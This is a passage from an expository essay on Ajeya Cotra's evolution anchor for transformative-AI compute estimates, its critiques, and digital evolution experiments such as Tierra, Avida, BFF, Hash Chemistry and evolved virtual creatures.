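In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in *Draft report on AI timelines* to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing this would take, so she based several guesses on biology. One, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, was the amount of computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. The largest, called the evolution anchor, was the amount that all brains have done since the first neurons.

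The evolution anchor has three inputs:

- Time: nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.
- Population: about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment.
- Brain: the average animal performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

Multiplying the last two gives 10^25 FLOP per second for all brains together, and over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

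The estimate uses nematodes because tiny animals were probably about as common for almost all of evolutionary history as they are now, while humans were far rarer. By Cotra's figures, seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second in total, nearly as much as all the nematodes.

She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast. She also expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two years until it had dropped by a factor of about 100,000, bringing it to 10^36 FLOP by 2100. When she shared the draft, she warned readers that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

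In the same unit, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is just below the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41. Both calculations use a rate of 10^25 FLOP per second for all brains together and differ only in how many seconds they count. Performing 10^41 FLOP in one year would require a computer running at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP per second.

This agreement is weak reassurance, because Shulman and Bostrom get that rate only with the model of a neuron that needs the least computation. If a human brain has about 10^11 neurons and does 10^15 FLOP per second, each neuron does 10^4 FLOP per second. At that rate, their 10^25 neurons would perform 10^29 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^45 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. That is probably too high, since human neurons have unusually many connections, but one reasonable choice can change the answer by a factor of 10,000. The figure for the human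 brain is also very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, whose review of the subject Cotra relied on, found estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

### Worlds, bodies and luck

The anchor includes only brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that neurons need something to respond to, so the computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. A program that learns Go, for example, needs a board as well as a player. He didn't claim to know how detailed the simulated surroundings would have to be. As possible reference points, he offered the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and the much larger machines that simulate the atmosphere.

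In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected this and other criticisms and tried to quantify each. They worked on it part-time during a 2023 mentorship programme and published it as a draft. Running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an atmospheric simulator for as long would take 4 × 10^29, both negligible next to 10^41.

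But this assumes that all the animals share one small world. If each of the 10^21 nematodes had its own Minecraft, the worlds would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains. It would be more realistic to use as much computation for the world as for the brains, which would only double the total. The world would then get 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10^10 for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Each patch five metres square would have as much computing power as the hardware that runs Minecraft, which seems generous for an animal the size of a person. Divided among the nematodes, however, the same computation would give each one only 10,000 FLOP per second to simulate its body, the soil around it and all its neighbours. So doubling the total might be enough if the nematodes don't matter much, but far too little if they do.

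Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the simplest world that could still produce intelligence, but gave up after about 15 hours. One good reason they gave is that the anchor is supposed to describe the computation evolution actually used. If we shrink the planet and reduce the population, we have to guess whether evolution could have produced intelligence with less.

Jennifer Lin, another critic whose work they summarise, would add the cost of simulating bodies, with sensors and limbs to connect each brain to its surroundings. She also thinks evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do. Brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, for instance, and can change it during an animal's life. She didn't quantify either point.

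At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate every atom. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each contain 10^38 atoms, which the estimate multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment. Simulating all of these atoms for 10^16 seconds, at one operation per atom per second, takes 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one operation is almost certainly too few and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. There is also little reason to think that intelligence depends on the position of every atom in the body.

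Ege Erdil tried to avoid these choices by starting from energy. By his figures, the Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, almost all of it from sunlight. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, and at the temperature of outer space this budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
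- 4 to 5 because real systems don't reach the limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- 2 because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than space

This leaves around 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The energy budget is well known, but the deductions are rough and could total anywhere from 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Even a correct estimate would not cover what a simulation needs, because imitating a natural process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself.

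Luck could also increase the computation needed. If intelligence evolves on only a few of the planets where life begins, one rerun of the Earth's history would probably fail to produce it. Erdil estimated that correcting for this would add at most six orders of magnitude, raising the anchor to 10^47, and would add nothing if the important abilities all evolved within the last 10 million years. His estimate depends on Hanson's model of hard steps, and the evidence for that model is weak.

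### What engineers could leave out

There are also good reasons to expect that engineers could use less computation than a faithful rerun of evolution would need. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A better brain can also do an animal more harm than good, since brains use energy and take time to mature, and in a dangerous place few animals live long enough to use what they have learned. An engineer could drop the lethal mutations, keep the simulated animals alive and make intelligence an advantage. Cotra added that natural populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and that whether one animal leaves descendants is a very noisy test of its genes.

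Engineers may be able to test a simulated animal for less than its natural lifetime, in a world that contains only what the test requires. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. They also consider giving the evolving programs robot bodies in the real world, which is perfectly realistic and requires no computing to simulate. But large robots learn in real time, so important developments might take millions of years.

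They could not say whether all this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25. At the low end of their table, a reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would bring the total down to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than developers have already used on single AI models. Even a reduction of 20 would not be enough at the high end.

Nearly every way to reduce the computation depends on people supplying something, so the first section's question about how much they supply matters here. If their tests don't reward using perception, memory and goals together, the search will take little computation but will produce something that is merely good at the tests. We don't yet know the answers to the other three questions, which are what would vary, how long selection would take in a simpler world, and whether novelty would continue. Nobody has run the experiment, and we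 can't answer them by counting neurons.

Ahuja and Schmidt proposed a lower figure. Like Erdil, they started with the energy that reaches the Earth, but they converted it into FLOP at the efficiency of a human body. They reasoned that a joule does more computing in a human than on average across the Earth, where most of the energy only warms the air, sea and ground. In their summary, they recommend 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP as a new upper bound in place of 10^41. Their table of results has 1.67 × 10^40 as the upper bound and 1.79 × 10^37 as the best guess, so the figure in the summary seems to combine the digits of the best guess with the exponent of the upper bound.

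That slip is harmless, but a larger problem is that their best guess is far below what their figures imply. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, so a brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second gives 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that efficiency gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, over a billion times their best guess. Their calculation must therefore contain another very large discount, which affects the answer much more than the efficiency of the human body does. Their figures don't give us much reason to prefer 10^40, or 10^37, to 10^41.

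Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. That inefficiency is a reason to expect AI to need less computing than evolution did, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to rerun evolution. If anything, it suggests that engineers who want intelligence should use another method.

### How far away 10^41 is

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training a single AI model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach the anchor in log(2 × 10^14) / log 5 ≈ 20 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives a slower growth rate of 3.6 times a year, based on data and projections from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, reaching the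 anchor would take about 26 years. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years at 5x a year | Years at 3.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's requirement by 2100 | 10^36 | 13 | 17 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess | 1.8 × 10^37 | 15 | 19 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 20 | 26 |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10^45 | 26 | 33 |
| Cotra's anchor with bad luck | 10^47 | 29 | 36 |
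| Shulman and Bostrom's upper end | 4 × 10^51 | 36 | 45 |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 48 | 60 |

The table puts even a simulation of every atom within a lifetime, but only by extending exponential growth far beyond the point where it could continue. It therefore doesn't show that the disagreements hardly matter. Training compute has grown because companies have spent more, chips have become cheaper and training runs have become longer. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and runs cannot keep getting longer.

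Energy sets a firmer limit. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If an operation erases at least 100 bits, the lower of Erdil's figures, the evolution anchor's 10^41 operations need at least 3 × 10^22 joules. The world generates roughly 10^20 joules of electricity a year, so even physically perfect computers would need about 300 years of present output. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory get around this limit. Today's AI chips manage something like 10^12 operations per joule, millions of times fewer than Landauer's limit allows. They would need as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 25,000 years, while evolution had a billion years of sunlight.

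At 10^36 operations, perfect computers could do the work with less than 1% of the world's annual electricity, but today's chips would need about 10,000 years' worth. Evolving intelligence on computers therefore depends much more on finding ways to reduce the computation than on waiting for better hardware. It may become possible with much better chips if the computation can be reduced by 5 orders of magnitude or more, but without any reduction it probably won't happen on Earth.

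Speed is also a problem, and more chips cannot solve it. Generations have to follow one another, so fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would require a simulated animal that takes a year to grow up to do so in about 0.03 seconds. Extra chips let engineers simulate more animals at once, but they do much less to speed up each life. Engineers would need shorter lives or far fewer generations, which would again depart from what evolution did.

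### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

Cotra's forecast, which combined all her anchors, put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten argues that this date no longer seems plausible, mainly because the forecast underestimated growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, because each year computing grew by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

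Cotra expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves at very different rates on different tasks, and faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy one like matching AlexNet. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

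This doesn't tell us whether 10^41 is right. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours or days. The review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of Cotra's 10^41, but its argument doesn't depend on the difference. We also can't assume that evolution on computers has needed only a third as much compute each year, because those gains came in gradient training. Evolutionary search would need improvements of its own, perhaps from language models that propose better mutations.

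GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took far less computation to train than the evolution anchor estimates for rerunning evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for its training, which equals about two seconds of the evolution anchor. If brain computation were a good guide to ability, GPT-4 should be about as capable as what the world's nematodes could evolve in two seconds. They take this as a reason to doubt the whole framework. It's certainly a reason not to use the anchor to predict when AI will arrive, though GPT-4 also learned from a great deal of human writing, which the first animals didn't have.

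Astral Codex Ten describes current forecasts of human-level AI as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. These forecasts cover AI built by any method, so they could come true without any population, mutation or selection. If gradient training produces human-level AI in 2035, for example, that won't be evidence that evolution could have done it by then, and engineers will have one less reason to pay for an attempt to evolve it.

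## Programs that copy themselves in Tierra and Avida

Nobody has rerun the evolution of nervous systems on a computer, but much smaller evolution experiments can run on a laptop. Since about 1990, researchers have studied digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Nobody chooses which programs reproduce, so the process is closer to natural selection than it was with Mitchell's bit strings. These experiments can show whether evolution in a computer keeps going once it has started, which counting neurons cannot show.

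### How Tierra works

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early system, Tierra. As Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explains, its creatures live in a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Each creature is a stretch of instructions with its own simulated processor, which carries them out one after another. Ray wrote the first creature by hand. This ancestor has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself:

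1. It finds the pattern that marks its beginning and the pattern that marks its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, until none are left.
4. It divides. The copy gets a processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 2.

The cycle takes 839 steps the first time and 813 after that. Tierra gives each processor a short turn, so creatures compete for time as well as for space. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts to kill creatures. It usually kills the oldest first, but creatures that make many errors die sooner.

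Mutations come from three sources. About one bit flips at random somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally give slightly wrong results.

Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes better. It has only 32 instructions, and they contain no numerical addresses. Instead, a jump carries a short pattern of zeros and ones, and the processor moves to the nearest complementary pattern, even if that pattern is inside another creature.

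### Parasites

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and a single mutation could produce one. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the pattern that marks the start of its copying routine. Flipping one bit there makes the pattern identical to the one that marks the creature's end. The creature then measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine. But creatures in Tierra can run each other's code, although they can't overwrite it. When a parasite jumps to a copying routine, it reaches a neighbour's and uses it to copy itself.

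Creatures of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved that got around it. Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine reset the parasite's processor so that it copied the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out. Among the survivors, creatures of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only next to others like them. Cheaters of 27 instructions then got in between these neighbours and captured the processors they were passing along.

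Ray had not designed any of these relationships. The parasites also helped to keep the soup diverse. When he switched mutation off and put 20 sizes of creature together, eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite.

Like the foxes and rabbits, these creatures kept changing what the others needed to do well, but most of them succeeded by getting shorter. The parasites had lost their copying routine, and the social creatures were 24% smaller than the ancestor.

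Ray's longest runs cast doubt on his description of his creatures' evolution as open-ended. In these runs, a creature's computing time was proportional to its length. Creatures of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of running time. Then creatures of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million instructions of running time. These kept displacing one another, but Ray never saw them give way to anything much larger. His longest run lasted 2.86 billion instructions, or roughly 9,000 generations at the ancestor's pace. When he gave large creatures an advantage, their size usually levelled off in the upper hundreds too, although one run produced creatures of more than 23,000 instructions.

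Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, describe Tierra's dynamics as "limited but interesting", which seems fair.

### Evolving EQU in Avida

Creatures in Tierra did nothing but copy themselves and exploit each other. A later system, Avida, gives its digital organisms other tasks. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test Darwin's explanation that organs like the eye evolve through many intermediate forms.

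Each population began as 3,600 copies of a handwritten program on a grid. The program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each new program replaced either its parent or one of its parent's eight neighbours. Copying the original program introduced 0.225 mutations on average.

A program received computing time in proportion to its length, and it could multiply its share by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings that it read in. Each function had a reward, which a program could receive once in its lifetime by outputting exactly the right answer.

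| Function | The output is 1 where | Fewest NAND operations needed | Computing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A or B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
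| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions got 2^25 (about 34 million) times as much computing time as a program of the same length that performed none.

EQU is the hardest. NAND is the only logic operation among Avida's 26 instructions, and a program needs at least five NAND instructions to compute EQU, along with instructions that move the numbers into place. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

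They ran 50 populations for 15,873 generations each, measured at the ancestor's pace, and 23 populations evolved EQU.

In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a birth in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110, one of the most harmful, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had this version of the program, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU.

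The harmful mutation might have come just before a very good one by chance. To check, the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, and the program lost EQU. The harmful mutation had been a stepping stone to a better program. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on it.

One mutation completed EQU in this population, but most of the instructions it needed were already there. The program had 60 instructions by then, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35.

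Lenski and colleagues then ran ten populations in each of 36 environments where one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and at least once in every environment, so no particular simple function was essential. But when they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though more programs arose in them, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

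EQU is clearly much harder to evolve without the smaller rewards, but 50 failures don't prove that it can't happen. If EQU evolved 5% of the time, 50 failures in a row would still happen in about one experiment out of 13.

The researchers expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer about biology, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence in a computer. Avida mixes natural selection with a fitness function, because the programs copy themselves but people wrote the table of rewards. The table rewards a series of increasingly difficult functions that lead up to EQU, and nobody has a table like that for general intelligence.

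### Learning from a wrong turn

Programs that performed EQU had inherited the ability and learned nothing during their lives. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, used digital organisms to study how learning begins. The ancestral organism could neither move nor learn. The researchers put its descendants in four environments with trails of food, where signals along the trail indicated which way the trail went next.

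Michigan State University's *Evolution of Learning Is Key to Better Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the order in which the abilities evolved. Simple movements came first and led some organisms into food by accident. The ability to tell signals apart came next, followed by a reflex for backing up after a wrong turn. Finally, a few organisms evolved associative learning. After a wrong turn, they linked the signal they had met to the direction they should have taken, and they followed the rest of the trail without a mistake. Some could relearn when the researchers switched the signals halfway along.

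This is a small amount of adaptive integration. One organism used sensing, memory and movement together to get food, and it adjusted within its own lifetime when the signals changed, which an inherited habit couldn't do.

But the trails were a very narrow environment, and the researchers supplied much of it, including the instructions for sensing and moving and the food that rewarded good navigation. Even with this help, learning was uncommon. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) studied which earlier mutations make learning more likely to evolve, and they call it a "rare yet evolvable trait" in Avida.

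### Would more time be enough?

Avida can run tens of thousands of generations in a few hours, but running these experiments for longer may not be enough to produce the adaptive integration that humans have.

The populations that were rewarded only for EQU give one reason for doubt. Lenski and colleagues worked out that 16 mutations, together with three instructions the ancestor already had, could produce EQU. If only one set of 16 instructions worked, a random guess would have a one in 26^16 chance of finding it, or about one in 4 × 10^22. At 21.5 million guesses per run, finding it would take about 2 × 10^15 runs. The true odds are far better because many different programs perform EQU, but running a search for ten times as long does little to make up for missing stepping stones.

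The results of Lenski's other long experiment are more hopeful. In 1988, he founded 12 populations from the descendants of a single *E. coli* bacterium (Holmes, 2008, *Bacteria make major evolutionary shift in the lab*). The bacteria live in flasks with a little glucose. All 12 populations have kept gaining fitness, measured in competition with their ancestor, though more slowly than at first.

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. When the researchers replayed the population's history, they found that the change depended on an accumulation of unpredictable earlier events, much as EQU depended on earlier mutations in Avida. The bacteria have also surprised them with other new ways of living in such simple surroundings. The experiment's website, The LTEE,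 gives the example of different lineages that coexist in one flask.

The citrate eaters appeared only after 30,000 generations, and Avida's populations ran for only about half that long, so a plateau in a short run may not be permanent. But the extra time let the bacteria exploit something that had been in the flasks from the start and that *E. coli* could already digest without oxygen. Once a population in Avida has found all nine functions, the table has no more for it to find, however long the run lasts.

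### Measuring evolutionary activity

To compare artificial evolution with the real thing, researchers need a measure that works for both. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard based theirs on persistence. Suppose each kind of organism has a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time in which that kind exists. Kinds that selection preserves build up high counts, while most useless ones disappear early. Three statistics then describe the system:

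- diversity, the number of kinds present
- mean cumulative activity, the average count of the kinds present
- new activity, the rate at which new kinds persist long enough to suggest that selection is keeping them

Some kinds will last by luck, so the researchers also run a "shadow" of the system in which survival and reproduction are random, and they look for persistence beyond what the shadow produces.

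Bedau, Snyder, Brown and Packard (1997) applied measures of this type to two artificial systems and the fossil record. A year later, Bedau, Snyder and Packard sorted long-term evolution into three classes, according to whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. They tested Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which simple agents compete for resources. The fossil record of roughly the last 540 million years showed unbounded growth, but Echo did not.

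The fossil record is a slightly unfair standard. Younger rocks tend to be better preserved, which makes life look as if it diversified more than it did, and nobody can run a shadow model of the Earth for comparison. "Unbounded" can only mean unbounded so far. The measure also doesn't show what any of the activity was for, and a simple microbe that survives unchanged for a billion years scores very well.

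### Why artificial evolution levels off

The most obvious explanation is that the organisms exhaust the opportunities in their environment. In Avida, the table of rewards limits those opportunities. Tierra has no such table, and Ray expected its creatures to provide new opportunities for each other, as plants and animals do. They did for a while, but they had little to take from each other, and nearly every relationship that evolved was a new way to get a copying routine or a processor.

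Selection for fast copying may also favour short programs. A program that drops an unused instruction finishes copying itself sooner, and it loses nothing unless that instruction would be useful in its environment. This would help explain why programs shrank both among Tierra's parasites and in the Avida populations that were not rewarded for performing simple functions. It can't be the full explanation, because Ray's longest runs still levelled off even though large creatures got proportionally more time.

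Mutation also limits how large Tierra's creatures can grow. At Ray's mutation rate, about 3 to 8% of the ancestor's copies contain an error. A creature of 1,000 instructions would average 0.4 to 1 errors per copy, so its offspring would often be defective. Two of Ray's communities died soon after their creatures had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and he suspected that their genomes had "melted". Larger organisms need more accurate copying. Life on Earth evolved ways to repair DNA, but Tierra's creatures had no way to lower their error rate.

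Scale could matter too. Tierra held a few hundred creatures and Avida 3,600, while each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria. Finally, some critics think any algorithm will inevitably plateau.

The best evidence is for the environment, because Lenski and colleagues changed only the rewards and successes fell from 23 in 50 to none. But they tested whether programs would evolve one particular function, so the result doesn't prove that a richer environment would keep evolution going indefinitely.

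### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Ray and Lenski both began with a handwritten ancestor. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs run in BFF, a language the team adapted from a deliberately minimal one. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer uses no fitness function. In every round, it joins the programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and separates the halves again. Programs can write on themselves and on their partners, so both halves may change.

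Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs took over the soup in about 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often without random mutation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other. In another language, SUBLEQ, handwritten self-copiers spread quickly, but none appeared on its own. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in an easier variant of the language, and they suspect that this is too long to arise by chance.

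A July 2026 follow-up by two of the same researchers and three colleagues weakens the conclusion about rewriting (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). In *BFF*, they used a test that can recognise a single self-copier before it spreads, and counted how many programs they had to check, on average, to find the first self-copier.

| Where the programs came from | Programs checked |
|---|---|
| BFF, with programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
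| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more helpful byte made common | 94,000 |

Well-chosen random bytes therefore produced a self-copier about 50 times sooner than BFF did. (Knierim and colleagues give the last improvement as a factor of 25, apparently because they compared it with the number of interactions, and each interaction yields two programs.)

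However, random search did better than BFF only after people had chosen which bytes it should favor. When the researchers made all 256 byte values equally likely and changed about one byte in 200 at a time, they had to check 950 million programs. Programs also still have to interact for a self-copier to take over the soup.

So self-copying programs can arise fairly easily without a designer in some simple languages. This means people don't have to write the first self-copier, as they did in Tierra and Avida, but it doesn't solve the plateau. After self-copiers took over, new families sometimes replaced old ones, and on a grid several variants competed for a long time. In one of the other set-ups, the self-copiers kept changing but stayed broadly similar. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the dynamics as increasingly complex, but their measure of complexity also rises when a soup fills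 with copies of one structured program. None of the programs they describe evolved to do anything beyond copying.

### Hash Chemistry

If organisms level off because they have a limited number of possible forms, letting them grow might help. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry models are built on this idea. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns an input of any size into an effectively arbitrary number, and Sayama uses that number to score each pattern. Larger patterns can take vastly more forms than small ones, so there should always be a better one to find.

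In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) review the family and extend its latest version, in which patterns are connected groups of filled cells on a square grid. The computer picks two filled cells at random and scores the patterns they belong to. The higher-scoring pattern then copies itself over the other, with some errors.

On grids up to 300 cells wide, the patterns stayed at an average of two or three cells for 20,000 steps. This casts doubt on the claim that the model shows unbounded growth in complexity, which Horiguchi and Sayama repeat from earlier, shorter experiments. The number of different patterns that had ever copied themselves kept rising. But if there are 1,000 types of cell, as in their other experiments, a row of three cells can take a billion forms, so the count could keep rising for a very long time without any pattern doing anything new.

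On grids at least 320 cells wide, half or more of the runs ended with giant patterns of tens of thousands of cells. The giants won because the computer picks cells rather than patterns, so a pattern with 1,000 cells enters far more contests than a pattern with two. They did not win by scoring well, since the average score tended to fall as the average size rose. On small grids, the edges had cut off growing patterns before they could take over. When the researchers joined opposite edges, which removed the boundary, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids. They always filled about 65% of the space, which came to 26,000 cells on a grid 200 cells wide and 82,000 on one 360 cells wide, so the size of the grid limits how large they can grow.

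The growth of the giants is adaptive only in the sense that larger patterns leave more copies, because their size doesn't help them do anything except occupy space. An older version of Hash Chemistry, which has no grid, is a better example of adaptation. In that version the higher-scoring pattern always wins, and both scores and sizes kept rising. The adaptation is real, but the score is arbitrary, so a higher one doesn't mean that a pattern can perceive, remember or do more than its ancestors could.

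Horiguchi and Sayama got more variety by letting the winner of some contests depend on the particular pair, so that A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. The number of different patterns was highest when this applied to about 40% of contests. When it applied to all of them, the patterns stayed small and simple. This gives some support to Ray's hope that organisms can keep evolution going by acting as each other's environment, as long as some advantages hold against everyone.

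For future versions, they suggest replacing the hash function with something like a language model, which could evaluate patterns of any size by their meaning. That would probably make the winners more interesting, but the model's standards would come from human writing.

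## Simulated creatures with bodies and senses

A simulated animal with legs, eyes and a controller to connect them is a stricter test of integration than the earlier examples. The programs that arose from random bytes sensed nothing, and the organisms that learned to follow trails in Avida had only a few signals to guide them.

### Karl Sims's block creatures

The best-known early examples are the animals built from simulated blocks in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994). Their genes described body and nervous system together. Each gene node stood for one type of block and specified its size, its joint, and a small circuit of sensors, neurons and muscles. *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994) explains that the genes had to define each part's circuitry only once, and the growth process then copied it. A swimmer with four flippers could therefore have genes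 for only one flipper, and a single mutation could change all four along with their wiring.

Each population had several hundred creatures. The computer tested them on one task, then copied, combined and mutated the genes of the most successful. In separate runs, Sims selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for a green cube. Some creatures swam after a light, so sensors, neurons and body had evolved to work together in a single creature.

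But Sims chose the tasks, and the creatures inherited all their wiring and could not learn new tasks. Some also cheated in unexpected ways. A creature that exploits an error in the simulated physics will score well only in a world with the same error.

### Bodies that learn faster

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, combined evolution with learning during each creature's lifetime. Only the body evolved. It had a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, which allowed about 10^18 different designs. Every new creature started with a random neural network and learned to control its body by reinforcement learning, a kind of gradient training that adjusts the network to earn more reward. The procedure was:

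1. Create 576 random bodies and give each one 5 million steps of practice. The average reward near the end of practice is the body's fitness.
2. Pick four bodies at random and copy the fittest, with a mutation such as an extra limb or a looser joint.
3. Train the child from scratch, add it to the population and remove the oldest member.

The computer repeated the last two steps until it had trained about 4,000 bodies, which took ten generations on average and less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

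The researchers did this in three environments. The first was flat. The second had hills, steps and rubble in a new arrangement each time. In the third, the creatures also had to push a box across the rough ground to a target. The box-pushers evolved arms that reached forward like pincers.

To test whether the bodies were useful for other tasks, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best from each environment and trained them on eight new ones, including climbing a slope, getting past obstacles and moving a ball. The controllers again started from nothing. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. With a fifth of the practice, bodies from both rough environments beat the flat-ground bodies on all eight.

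Evolution also favoured bodies that learned faster. Within ten generations, the time the best creatures needed to reach a fixed standard had halved. In one lineage on flat ground, the eighth-generation body took a fifth of a lifetime to match the performance the first-generation body had reached after a full lifetime.

This is a version of the Baldwin effect, in which abilities that ancestors had to learn become easier to learn, or even innate, in their descendants. Suppose newborn antelopes have to learn to walk, and lions catch many of the slow learners. Antelopes born with steadier legs learn sooner, so more of them survive and pass on that trait. After many generations, walking takes very little practice, although no antelope inherited what its parents had learned.

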